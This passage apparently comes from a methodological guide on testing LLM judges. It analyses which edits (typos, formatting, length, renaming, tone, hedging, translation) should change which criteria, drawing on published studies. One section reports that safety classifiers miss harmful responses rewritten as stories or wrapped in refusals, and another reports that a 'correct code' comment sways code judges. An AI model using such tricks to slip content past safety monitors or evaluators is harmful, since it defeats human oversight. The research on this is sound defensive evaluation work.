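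A more basic objection is that a differential boost cannot show that the test still measures the same skill. Suppose that when a teacher reads the tests aloud, a struggling reader gains 6 points in mathematics and 9 in reading, while a fluent reader's scores stay at 16 and 15. Both tests show a perfect differential boost, but if decoding print is part of reading, only the mathematics test still measures the same skill. Students who can't decode print gain most when the test no longer requires it. The boost therefore can't be interpreted until someone decides whether decoding is part of the skill being tested.

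The same applies if a tester corrects the spelling of essays before a judge scores them. If the badly spelled essays gain a point and the well-spelled ones gain nothing, the judge may have been scoring argument and wrongly penalized spelling, or scoring writing quality and rightly penalized it.

### Which criteria should a change affect?

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, tried to fix the boundaries between criteria before testing any judges. They read about 300 papers, selected 11 common quality aspects, which serve as criteria for a judge, and arranged them in a tree. Each wider criterion includes those below it:

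- Overall quality
  - Readability
    - Fluency
      - Grammaticality
    - Coherence
    - Simplicity
  - Adequacy
    - Faithfulness
      - Non-contradiction
      - Non-hallucination
    - Informativeness

They then designed 18 targeted perturbations, edits that each damage a text in one respect. An edit should lower the scores for the criterion it targets and every criterion above it in the tree (a directional relation), and leave the other scores unchanged (an invariance relation). For example, spelling mistakes should lower the scores for grammaticality, fluency, readability and overall quality, but not for coherence or informativeness.

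The 1,000 edited texts included summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables. Simple rules produced four kinds of edit, and GPT-4 produced the other 14 kinds from handwritten examples, with manual checks on a sample.

To check the tree, Hu and colleagues asked 40 annotators to compare original and damaged texts using written definitions of the criteria. With detailed definitions, the annotators' most common answer matched the tree for 94.4 percent of the 198 combinations of an edit and a criterion. With definitions that did little more than repeat the criterion's name, such as "whether the target is fluent", the figure fell to 76.8 percent.

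The 94.4 percent match is somewhat inflated because it pools 16 answers for each combination, from four annotators on each of four texts. Taking the most common answer for each text and then a vote across the four texts gives a match of 87.9 percent. Four source texts are also very few, and an edit that works as intended on these may not on others.

The annotators did not always follow even a detailed definition. The definition of fluency listed repetition as a fault, but they tended to ignore it. After talking to them, Hu and colleagues concluded that repetition is common and easy to overlook. GPT-3.5 also mostly ignored it, lowering fluency scores by only 0.20 points on a scale of 1 to 5. This should count as an error if the tester goes by the definition's wording, but not if the tester goes by the annotators' practice.

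Other results are harder to excuse. The table shows how many points GPT-3.5 deducted on average when given the detailed definitions. Bold marks the scores that should fall according to the tree.

| Edit | Grammaticality | Coherence | Readability | Faithfulness | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | **3.65** | 1.16 | **3.06** | 0.69 | **1.70** |
| Conflicting facts | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.95 | **3.49** | **3.09** |
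| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | **0.15** | **0.16** | 0.12 | **0.12** |

Spelling mistakes lowered grammaticality scores by 3.65 points, as they should, but they also lowered informativeness scores by 0.61, although the reader learns the same facts. Conflicting facts lowered readability scores by 2.95 points. In one source dialogue, Brian tells Josh that other tablet brands are better than Apple, but in the edited summary he calls Apple the best brand. The edited summary is false but no harder to read. GPT-3.5 also barely penalized some damage that should have lowered its scores. Putting sentences in the wrong order lowered coherence scores by only 0.15 points, and deleting a sentence lowered informativeness scores by 0.11.

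Vague definitions don't seem to be the main cause. GPT-3.5 behaved much the same with short and long definitions, and it remained sensitive to grammar and contradictions even when the criterion was blank. Telling it explicitly to consider only the given criterion helped slightly, but not stably. Hu and colleagues suspect that the model has a default way of judging quality, which it applies whatever the criterion. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at responding to relevant damage but worse at ignoring irrelevant damage. These results are for model versions from late 2023 and are not estimates for current judges.

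### Do newer judges confuse criteria?

Human raters confuse criteria too. In the halo effect, a rater's general impression of a text influences their scores for its separate qualities. Sunkavalli measured halo in more recent AI judges as the correlation left between a judge's sub-scores after accounting for differences between the essays. On two sets of English school essays, the judges' median halo was .19 for the first set and .37 for the second. The two trained human raters had .36 and .47 on the first set and .53 and .59 on the second. No judge exceeded the higher of the two human values. An earlier comparison, which used different essays for the judges and the humans, had suggested the opposite, so Sunkavalli considers the question open.

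As a remedy, he also tested asking for each sub-score in a separate call. This lowered the median halo from .31 to .16 across six cheaper judges scoring the Brazilian essays. At least part of the confusion seems to come from scoring everything at once.

Correlated scores do not prove that a judge is confusing criteria, since work that is good in one way is often good in others. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), scores on five criteria correlated at 0.45 to 0.74 across 210 attempts, yet each criterion added information to the decision about whether to accept the work. Targeted edits provide better evidence because they change one quality and are meant to leave the rest unchanged.

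Another test for confusion keeps the text fixed and changes which other criteria the judge assesses in the same call. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared verdicts on criteria assessed one at a time with verdicts on the same criteria assessed as a list. For Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, 88.7 percent of individual verdicts stayed the same, but all of the verdicts stayed the same in only 36 percent of conversations. The second figure is lower because a single changed verdict is enough to exclude a conversation. The lists had up to ten criteria, and if each verdict had an independent 88.7 percent chance of staying the same, all ten would do so only about 30 percent of the time. Random variation explains few of the changes, because verdicts agreed at least 98 percent of the time when the judge ran again with the same list.

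The study treats any such change as interference, which is usually reasonable. But a neighboring criterion can also help clarify what another one covers. A judge scoring a health reply only for clarity might take off a point because the reply omits the dosage. If the judge also sees the criterion "states the dosage", it has reason not to count the omission against clarity.

Sunkavalli and the interference study therefore show that a judge's score for one quality can still depend on what else it assesses. But neither tested whether making a text worse in one quality changes its scores for the others, so they don't show whether a current judge would take 2.95 points off a text's readability score for a false claim.

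### Why "overall quality" often leaves the relation open

A vague criterion makes it harder to say whether a judge has confused it with another. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's scores for different criteria became more alike as the definitions became less detailed. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* found that more detailed prompts made judges more consistent on TopicalChat, a collection of dialogues. But a judge can consistently apply a boundary that nobody chose, so the details also have to match what the criterion's author wants.

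The most common vague criterion is probably "overall quality". Hu and colleagues collected definitions of it from earlier papers. Under one, raters give their overall impression, and a text without any strong flaws gets the top score, so a few typos might be allowed. Under another, raters judge how well the text represents its source, but also give it a low score if it could be improved in many ways. Typos don't change what the text conveys about its source, but correcting them would improve it, so a tester who adds typos can't tell from this second definition whether the score should fall.

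It helps to write overall quality as a combination of separate qualities. Let q₁ to qₙ be the correct scores for the components, and let A be the rule that combines them:

$$Q(y) = A(q_1(y), \ldots, q_n(y))$$

If a transformation T preserves every component, A receives the same component scores for T(y) as for y, so the overall score stays the same. This assumes that the list of components is complete, that the rule does not change between the two texts, and that A uses only the component scores. If a rater's overall impression reflects differences too small to change any component score, the overall score can still change.

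The converse is false, since the overall score can stay the same when the components change. Suppose the shop scores a reply by averaging its professionalism and its warmth. The original kettle reply might get 5 and 3, and the casual version 3 and 5, so both average 4. Or suppose the shop uses the lowest component score as the overall score. If a reply gets 2 for accuracy, making it less professional can lower its professionalism score from 5 to 3 while the overall score stays at 2. Equal overall scores therefore don't show that a change was harmless, and a tester who cares about professionalism has to test it separately.

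With an unknown rule, the tester may not even know whether the score should rise or fall. Give warmth a weight of w and professionalism a weight of 1 − w. The casual version gains two points for warmth and loses two for professionalism, so the change in the overall score is

$$\Delta Q = 2w - 2(1 - w) = 4w - 2$$

The casual version should score 0.4 points higher than the original if w is 0.6, the same if w is 0.5, and 0.4 points lower if w is 0.4, but the words "overall quality" don't specify w.

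Hu and colleagues don't give weights in their tree either, but they assume that damage to a component lowers every score above it. This is true if the scores above it are averages that give each component a positive weight, and the scale is fine enough to show the difference. It can fail if the overall score is the lowest component score. Even with detailed definitions, the annotators did not think that every edit aimed at fluency lowered overall quality.

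A tester can still use some pairs when nobody has specified the rule. Changing 30 days to 90 in the kettle reply makes it less accurate and improves nothing else, so the overall score should not rise under any sensible rule. Before using the casual version, the tester has to ask the shop how much warmth should count toward the score.

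## Fluency, formatting and length

Spelling, layout and length are easy to change automatically, so tests of judges often vary them. Even under a single criterion, two edits with the same name, such as two typos or two longer versions of a reply, can require different relations.

### Typos and grammar

The typos in the kettle reply don't affect its accuracy, but a judge of grammaticality should lower the score if its rubric covers spelling. The effect on readability is less clear, because two misspelled words barely slow a reader but twenty would slow anyone down. The tester can at least require that the readability score not rise.

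A typo can change a claim or make it unclear. If a missing digit makes the reply offer returns "within 3 days", the sentence is still grammatical and easy to read, but it is false. If the reply says "within 3p days", the customer can't tell whether the limit is 30 days or 39. The judge has reason to lower the accuracy score for this unclear limit if the rubric requires the reply to state the policy correctly, but not if it penalizes only false statements.

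| Typos in the kettle reply | Factual accuracy | Grammaticality, including spelling | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few, with every word recognizable | Same | Lower | Same or slightly lower |
| Many, with every claim still clear | Same | Lower | Lower |
| "within 3 days" | Lower | Same | Same |
| "within 3p days" | Depends on the rubric | Lower | Lower |

A tester who adds random typos to test an accuracy judge should leave numbers, names and negations alone.

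The name of a criterion can also mislead. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) collected human scores for 1,163 short descriptions of Java and Python functions. One criterion was "fluency & understandability", scored from 1 to 5. Descriptions that are easy to read get a 3, 4 or 5, depending on how much background knowledge the reader needs. Descriptions that are hard to read get a 2 if they are grammatical and a 1 if they are not. A grammatical slip should therefore lower the score of a hard description from 2 to 1, but should not change the score of an easy description that stays easy to read. A tester who saw only the word "fluency" would expect a lower score in both cases.

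### Invisible changes, layout and structure

In Markdown, which uses plain symbols to mark formatting, `**30 days**` and `__30 days__` both appear as bold type, so readers normally can't see a swap between them. But in an ordinary text message, a customer would see the asterisks or underscores. The judge usually receives the raw Markdown, so its instruction should include how the reply will be displayed to the reader.

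Layout changes, such as bold type or a bullet in front of a sentence, do not change the words or their order. They do not affect accuracy, but they often affect readability.

A change of structure, such as turning prose into a list, can also affect accuracy because it tends to drop linking words. "Keep the receipt, because we can't refund you without it" might become two bullets, "Keep the receipt" and "No refund without it", which leave the reader to work out the connection. Numbering the bullets can suggest an order that the prose did not. Whether a list should raise or lower readability depends on the text. A list makes seven steps for descaling a kettle easier to follow, but it doesn't do the same for an apology to a customer.

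When a task prescribes a format, a reply can fail because of its format alone. Suppose the shop's website needs replies in JSON, a notation that software reads field by field. Extra spaces between the fields change nothing, a missing comma can make the whole reply unusable, and a friendly paragraph is unusable even if all its facts are right. A judge of instruction following should pass only the reply with extra spaces, but a judge of factual accuracy should give all three the same score, provided it can still identify the facts.

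### Do format preferences show an error?

Even a small layout change can affect a judge. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) showed three judges the same correct answer twice, once plain and once with a Markdown bullet in front, and asked which was more faithful to the source text. The table shows how often each judge chose the bulleted version.

| Judge | 1–2 words, English | 1–2 words, Turkish | 16 or more words, Turkish |
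|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24% | 43% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 90% | 89% | 65% |

Adding a bullet doesn't make an answer more faithful, so neither version was better. But the judges had to choose A or B, so they had to break the tie somehow, and always choosing the plain version is no worse than choosing at random. A format preference would cause errors if it outweighed a real difference in faithfulness, but pairs that differ only in format can't show whether it does. The order of the versions was also fixed, so Gemini's figures may reflect a preference for a position. Position alone is a weaker explanation for DeepSeek's reversal between short and long answers, although the long answers also came from a different model. A format effect measured on two-word answers may not apply to paragraphs.

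*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared Markdown with plain prose that had the same content, and allowed ties. It scored each judge by the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose, averaged over both positions so that a preference for one position can't explain the results. A judge with no preference would score 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 70B 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10.

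Soumik expected a tie on every pair and calls the preference a bias. It would be a bias if the judge had been asked to assess accuracy, but his minimal baseline prompt asked for a verdict with reasoning and gave no rubric. A judge assessing overall quality may count layout as part of it.

To check whether Markdown made the answers more readable, he asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs. They preferred Markdown 57 percent of the time on average, while four of the five judges preferred it 73 to 97 percent of the time. This gap suggests that the judges favor Markdown too much, but it doesn't prove it, even if we ignore the small sample. If 57 percent of readers prefer Markdown in every pair, a judge that picks the version most readers prefer would be right to choose Markdown every time. If Markdown is instead clearly better in 57 percent of the pairs and clearly worse in the rest, a judge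 that chooses it 97 percent of the time makes many mistakes. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs several readers for each pair.

Naming the criteria doesn't fully solve the problem. Soumik also tried a prompt that listed accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and was run with the answers in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored 0.74 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.73. Of these criteria, only clarity has an obvious connection to layout. But two answers with identical content should tie on the other four, so even a slight advantage in clarity can rightly decide the verdict. A pairwise verdict doesn't record how large that advantage was. Separate scores for each criterion would show whether the judge also rated the Markdown version as more accurate, which would be an error.

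Soumik recommends giving all responses the same formatting before judging them, or telling the judge to disregard formatting. Either method makes sense when comparing content. For a chatbot whose users will see the layout, either would leave out part of what the judge should assess.

### Three ways to make a reply longer

"Verbosity" can mean repeating something, explaining it or adding new facts, and each affects the kettle reply differently. The expected relation therefore depends on the kind of verbosity as well as the criterion.

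| Addition to the reply | Concision | Coverage | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition: the same two conditions again | Lower | Same | Same |
| Explanation: "The receipt shows us when you bought it." | Lower, unless the customer needs the reason | Same, or higher if the rubric asks for reasons | Same if true, lower if false |
| New fact: "Refunds take five working days." | Lower, unless the customer needs to know | Higher if the rubric requires it, otherwise the same | Same if true, lower if false |

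The accuracy column assumes a rubric that gives full marks to a reply with no false claims. Some rubrics instead score the share of claims that are true. If k of a reply's n claims are true and somebody adds m more true ones, with m above zero, then

$$\frac{k+m}{n+m} > \frac{k}{n} \quad \text{whenever } k < n$$

If a judge scores replies by the percentage of claims that are true, a reply with one true and one false claim scores 50 percent. Adding two more true claims raises the score to 75 percent, although the customer still reads the same false claim. If the rule counts repeated claims separately, repeating the true claim once raises the score from 50 to 67 percent. A judge that follows this rule correctly would fail an invariance test on padding, which is a good reason to change the rule.

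A tester who asks a model for a longer version can't predict how accuracy will change, so the tester has to check the added claims. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) cites conflicting results from earlier studies. Some found more factual errors in the later parts of long texts, while another found that longer descriptions did not lead to more fabrication.

Published experiments don't always separate the three kinds of addition. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) uses a language model to add a few "explanatory or transitional phrases" without changing the meaning, and counts any systematic difference in score as bias. This is a fair test of a judge that scores accuracy. But explanatory phrases can make a difficult answer easier to follow, so a judge that scores clarity may be right to raise the score. Transitional phrases such as "with that in mind" rarely justify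 a higher clarity score.

Soumik used 50 pairs in which the longer version, about 2.8 times the length of the shorter, added elaboration but no new facts. On the same kind of scale, where positive numbers mean a preference for the longer version, Llama scored 0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.24, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. The expected verdict was again a tie, but Soumik also praises Claude's result on the grounds that a judge sensitive to quality might weakly favor the shorter version. A good judge should score 0 if the criterion is coverage of facts, and close to −1 if it is concision, which would make Claude's −0.12 a poor result. If the criterion is usefulness to a beginner, some of the elaboration may deserve a reward.

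In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut a full answer to about 40 percent of its length. All five judges chose the full answer at least 88 percent of the time, so they could recognize completeness. But a judge that simply favored long answers would also have done well on these pairs.

### Is a preference for length a bias?

Some of the evidence for length bias is only correlational. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that, for medical answers, a doubling of length was associated with rubric scores 0.59 points higher on one set of questions and 0.68 to 1.23 points higher on simulated conversations. It compared answers to the same question scored by the same judge, and controlled for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared. But it did not lengthen answers experimentally, so the longer ones may have deserved their higher scores because they included more warnings and dosages.

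People also tend to prefer longer responses. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tests speech models, reports a length preference of 12.9 percent for human judges and 17.3 percent for AI judges. If the human preference reflects useful information, only the 4.4-point difference looks suspicious, but people can also reward empty text, so their preference may not be justified either.

A cleaner test adds length that can't contain relevant information. In *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024) added the same sentences to every review in a set of scientific paper reviews, and the scores GPT-4o gave them rose significantly. Sentences that fit every paper contain nothing specific to any of them, so if the criterion is how informative the review is, the increase is an error. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier research in which meaningless extra text improved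 human evaluations, so agreement with people wouldn't show that GPT-4o's higher scores were correct.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, give a more formal version of the view that length is irrelevant. They divide an answer's attributes into causal ones, C, such as factuality and relevance, and spurious ones, SP, such as length and formatting. They then assume that the true reward R* for an answer to question Q satisfies

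$$R^* \perp SP \mid Q, C$$

The formula means that once we know the question and the causal attributes, knowing the length adds no information about how good the answer is. Long answers can still be better on average, because they may also be clearer or more complete. Srivastava and colleagues mention that length can change with clarity. So someone who thinks judges are responding to information can accept the formula and still expect longer answers to score higher.

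Whether padding is a neutral edit depends on which attributes belong to C. If C contains only factuality and relevance, padding can leave both unchanged, and a judge that rewards padding is biased. If C includes concision, padding an answer always changes C, so the score should fall.

In *REPA* (2025), a set of Russian responses, GigaChat Lite picked the longer response up to 56.82 percent of the time when judging relevance, while two other judges stayed below 40 percent. These figures don't establish a length bias by themselves, because they also depend on how often the longer response was better. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses a better measure, which takes the judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is right and subtracts its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is. A judge that is right 80 percent of the time in the first group and 60 percent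 in the second has a length bias of 20 points. This measure still assumes that the two groups are equally difficult.

The same work separately measures a preference for informative answers, using questions about images. The judges were more than 65 percent accurate when the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32 percent of the pairs. When the experimenters raised that share to 50 percent, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. A judge can therefore respond to information instead of length and still make errors. Preferring the more informative answer may be right if the criterion is coverage, but if the criterion is whether the answer matches the picture, a brief correct answer should beat a detailed wrong one.

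### Program code

Suppose the shop's chatbot uses this function:

```python
# Returns need a receipt and must happen within 30 days.
def can_return(days, has_receipt):
    return days <= 30 and has_receipt
```

Somebody removes the comment and minifies the rest:

```python
def can_return(a,b):return a<=30 and b
```

The function still works but is harder to read, because a colleague can no longer tell what `b` stands for. If the criterion is file size, as it might be for code that a web page loads, the shorter version is better.

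Each edit has exceptions. If another part of the program calls `can_return(days=12, has_receipt=True)`, the renamed version crashes because it has no input called `days`. Removing a false comment can make the code easier to read, and removing a comment at the top of a Python file that declares its character encoding can change how Python reads the file. If a task specifies a function's name, changing it is an error even if the calculation is right.

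Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested six judges using a criterion that covers only correctness. They took 200 programming problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one faulty human solution per problem, or 2,000 programs in total. After removing all existing comments, they made edits that should not affect the verdict. One edit replaced variable names with strings of 24 random letters. The table shows the share of Python programs that four of the judges accepted as correct.

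| Judge | Correct programs accepted, before and after renaming | Faulty programs accepted, before and after renaming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% → 87.3% | 36.9% → 44.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% → 84.3% | 36.5% → 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% → 73.0% | 19.3% → 31.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0% → 50.0% | 16.5% → 18.1% |

All four judges became more lenient after the renaming, which the criterion does not justify. If only the correct programs were counted, this would look like an improvement. In further tests, one-letter names made Gemini stricter, while random names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and more so the longer they were. Long random names should make a judge of readability stricter. All six judges date from 2024 or early 2025, so these numbers are not estimates for current models.

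Another edit adds functions that the program never calls. Adding one had no consistent effect across the judges. Adding eight made the Python programs more than five times as long and raised the share that Gemini accepted from 79.7 to 89.3 percent for correct programs and from 36.5 to 53.4 percent for faulty ones. Code that never runs doesn't affect whether the program works, so this is strong evidence against the idea that judges favor length only because longer texts contain more relevant information.

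Comments had the largest effects. Adding the comment "correct code" at the top of Python programs raised Llama 3.1 70B's acceptance of correct programs from 49.0 to 83.3 percent, and of faulty ones from 16.5 to 41.9 percent. When Moon and colleagues added comments that misdescribed the code, GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java programs fell from 86.5 to 59.8 percent. This drop was an error because the judge had to decide whether the code did the task, though a lower score for misleading comments would be right under a criterion that covers documentation.

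Some of these errors may come from difficulty understanding the code. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested models on program execution without asking them to judge anything. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.24 percent to around 76.40 percent after either renaming or other meaning-preserving edits. A model that relies on names to follow a program will judge correctness less well without them, even if it has no preference for any style. Telling the judge to ignore style would only help with errors caused by such a preference.

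Moon and colleagues had Gemini write test cases before giving its verdict. The average shift on faulty programs fell from 8.4 to 4.1 percentage points, but accuracy on unedited programs dropped from 71.6 to 66.8 percent.

A judge's explanation can reveal that the judge applied the wrong criterion. Crupi and colleagues read the explanations for a sample of wrong verdicts on code and found that judges had rejected working programs for being inefficient, although the prompt asked only whether the program did what its description required.

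## Tone, expressed confidence and language

Tone, expressed confidence and language can each be part of the message, so they are harder to dismiss as presentation than layout or spelling. Suppose a customer writes that a faulty kettle has burned her hand. The shop could answer, "Stop using the kettle and send it back for a refund," or it could start the same reply with "I'm so sorry you were hurt." The advice is identical, so a judge of accuracy should give both replies the same score, but a judge of empathy should score the second higher.

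### Tone under four criteria

A judge scoring empathy mostly assesses tone, so a tester can usually expect added sympathy to raise the score, unless the customer's message doesn't call for any, such as a question about opening hours. For professionalism, adding an apology could raise or lower the score, depending on the shop. Many shops would want the apology, but one whose lawyers worry about admitting fault might not.

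Constructiveness is usually a criterion for judging feedback. A teacher might write "Your opening is a mess. Start with the date of the fire" or "Your opening could be clearer. Start with the date of the fire." The two comments deserve the same score if the rubric defines constructive feedback as advice the pupil can act on, but the blunt one deserves a lower score if the rubric also requires encouragement. A tester who softens feedback also has to check that the correction is still there, because a model rewriting a harsh peer review, for example, can easily remove the criticism along with the harshness.

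Whether a change in style should change a harmfulness verdict depends on the kind of harm. A burglar can use instructions for breaking into a house equally well whether they appear in a story or a numbered list, so a judge of whether a reply helps with a crime should ignore the style. Under a rubric that covers harassment, tone can itself be the harm. For example, the sneering remark about a residents' association in Ludwick and Hsiao's toxicity test contains no dangerous information.

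### Safety judges and storytelling

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested whether safety judges give the same verdict when a response changes in style but not in meaning. They took 100 model responses, of which humans had labelled 50 unsafe and 50 safe, and had the model Mistral Nemo rewrite each one three times: as a bullet list, in a formal news tone and as a story. They instructed it to keep the meaning, keywords and information. Four openly available safety judges then classified every version. The table shows the false negative rate, which is the share of unsafe responses that a judge called safe.

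| Judge | Original | Bullet list | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench judge | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

The largest increase in the share of unsafe responses missed, 24 percentage points, was for the HarmBench judge on stories. It missed 6 of the 50 unsafe responses in their original form and 18 as stories. It also wrongly flagged fewer safe responses, 7 instead of 11, so its overall accuracy fell by only 8 points, although at least 16 of its 100 verdicts changed.

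Eiras and colleagues also checked whether the rewritten responses should keep their original labels. They collected new labels from people who had not seen the original ones, and these matched for 100 percent of the lists and stories and 99 percent of the news versions. This is good evidence that the labels should stay the same on a safe/unsafe scale. But on a finer scale of how much practical help a response gives, a story that is vaguer about the steps might deserve a lower score.

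A different safety policy could also change how the verdicts before and after a rewrite should relate. If a platform allows dark material in fiction, rewriting a response as a story may rightly change the verdict. Judges may not follow such a policy, though. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they were unlikely to change their evaluations when the safety definition they received differed from their own prior. A judge can therefore pass a test of style because its default safety standard happens to match the rubric.

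In a harsher experiment, Eiras and colleagues put a polite refusal before and after each response. The harmful content remained, so the correct verdict on harmfulness did not change, but WildGuard's false negative rate rose from 2 to 100 percent. If a judge were asked whether the response contains a refusal, it would be right to change its verdict. The refusals also made the responses much longer, and length seems to matter by itself. As the experimenters lengthened text added only at the end, the HarmBench judge's false negative rate rose from 12 to 94 percent.

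### What "I think" and "certainly" change

"I think you can return the kettle within 30 days if you have the receipt" makes the same main claim as the original reply. If the rubric covers only whether the stated policy is correct, the two versions should get the same score. But the hedged version gives the customer a reason to phone the shop and check, which makes it less useful to her, so it should probably score lower on helpfulness.

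The added words also affect calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements are true. If a chatbot says it is 70 percent sure of each of 100 answers, about 70 of them should be right. Calibration is a property of many answers, but a scoring rule can still assign a penalty to each one. A common rule is

$$\text{penalty} = (p - y)^2$$

where p is the stated probability that the answer is right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose readers take "I think" to mean 70 percent and "certainly" to mean 99 percent. For a correct answer, the penalty is 0.09 with "I think" and 0.0001 with "certainly". For a wrong answer, it is 0.49 with "I think" and 0.98 with "certainly". A judge of calibration should therefore prefer "certainly" when the answer is right and "I think" when it is wrong. The tester can't state the expected direction without knowing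 which it is, and so needs the kind of label that these tests were meant to avoid.

Honesty depends on the speaker as well as the text. An employee who has just checked the policy can honestly say "Certainly", but one who is guessing can't. Inserting the word changes how confident the reply sounds but not how confident the speaker is, and a judge that sees only the reply can't compare the two.

### Are judges wrong to penalize hedging?

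*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests judges with the 20 most common expressions of certainty and the 20 most common expressions of uncertainty in model outputs. One part has 2,000 answers to factual questions, with human labels for correctness. GPT-4o added the expressions to the answers, and people checked the results. The judge saw the question, a reference answer and the answer to evaluate, and had to decide whether that answer was correct. The table shows how often five judges accepted the 844 answers from GPT-4 that people had labeled correct.

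| Judge | Plain | With certainty | With uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Expressed uncertainty also made GPT-4o reject more of GPT-4's wrong answers, 88.6 percent instead of 82.1. GPT-4o was more likely to reject any hedged answer, right or wrong, so this increase is not evidence of better judgment.

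EMBER interprets the results as bias because the judges only had to compare each answer with a reference, and an expression of uncertainty doesn't change which answer the text gives. On a sample of 100 questions, human accuracy was 87.3 percent both for plain answers and for answers expressing certainty, and 87.0 percent for answers expressing uncertainty. But the instructions told these people to decide whether each answer matched the reference, so their results show that people can ignore hedging when the task calls for it. The results don't show that hedging makes no difference to ordinary readers.

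Another possible explanation is that the judges noticed a real change in the answers. More than a fifth of the expressions of uncertainty were "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "seems unlikely" or "I don't know", which express much more doubt than "I think". In the wrong place, "seems unlikely" denies the answer instead of just making it less certain. Even when the answer is still there, a rubric that covers only correctness may not make clear whether "I don't know, but it's Paris" counts as answering "Paris". The human results suggest that few of the edited answers had become incorrect, so this can explain only part of GPT-4o's 19-point drop.

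Errors are clearer in the other part of EMBER, which pairs a right answer with a wrong one for each of 823 instructions and has the judge pick the correct one. When only the right answer expressed uncertainty, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.3 to 88.3 percent and Llama 3 8B's from 77.0 to 46.8 percent. Expressing uncertainty does not make a right answer less correct than a wrong one, so the judges were wrong to change these verdicts. When both answers expressed uncertainty, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose slightly, to 78.9 percent, but 22.1 percent of its verdicts changed, some becoming right and others wrong.

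Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's outputs to GPT-3.5 Turbo's in 58.6 percent of comparisons, but in only 22.8 percent after the experimenters added expressions of uncertainty to GPT-4o's outputs. This is the most striking result but also the hardest to interpret, because both outputs could be correct. When both are correct, correctness gives no reason to choose either, and a judge that picks the answer without them may be picking the more useful one.

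Warning the judges about such expressions and asking them for step-by-step reasoning both reduced the effect without removing it. All five judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the effects may differ in size for current judges.

### Three ways to translate a test

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) states the common requirement that a multilingual judge's scores should reflect the quality of an output and not its language. Whether a test of this requirement is fair depends on what the tester translates and on the evaluation criterion. The table compares the expected score after a faithful translation with the score before it.

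| Translated part | Factual accuracy | Fluency | Cultural fit | Following the user's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Same | Same if the translation reads equally well | May change | Lower, unless the user wanted that language |
| Question and answer | Same, unless the right answer depends on where the user is | Same if the translation reads equally well | May change | Same |
| Rubric only | Same | Same | Same | Same |

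Translating only the answer creates a mismatch with the question, as the German kettle reply did.

Translating the question as well removes the mismatch but can suggest that the user is in a different country. "Call 911" is correct advice for an American with a burned hand, but someone who asks in German probably needs to call 112. Advice to tip 20 percent fits a restaurant in New York but not one in Tokyo, so a judge of cultural fit may be right to score the Japanese version lower. The tester can avoid this ambiguity by stating the user's country in both versions.

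Translating only the rubric leaves the question and answer unchanged, so every score should stay the same if the translation preserves the criterion. A careless translator might render "sensible" in "sensible advice" as the German "sensibel", which means "sensitive", and the judge would then score the advice for tact instead of good sense.

A translation error in an answer might drop the receipt condition from the kettle reply, making the reply less accurate, or turn a natural sentence into a stiff one, making it less fluent. A translator can also correct a mistake without saying so. If that mistake made one answer worse than the other, the translated pair no longer has the same winner. An error in a rubric is more damaging because it can affect every item the judge scores.

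*Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) left the rubric in English to keep the quality of prompt translation from influencing the judge. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared English instructions with fully translated material and found that English instructions were sufficient and often better. This may not hold for every judge, since *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* tested four judges across 27 languages and found that the effect of a prompting strategy depended on the judge. A tester can measure the effect of a rubric's language directly by keeping the answers fixed and varying only the language of the instruction, as *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) did with equivalent instructions in English, Korean, Chinese and Japanese.

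### How consistent are judges across languages?

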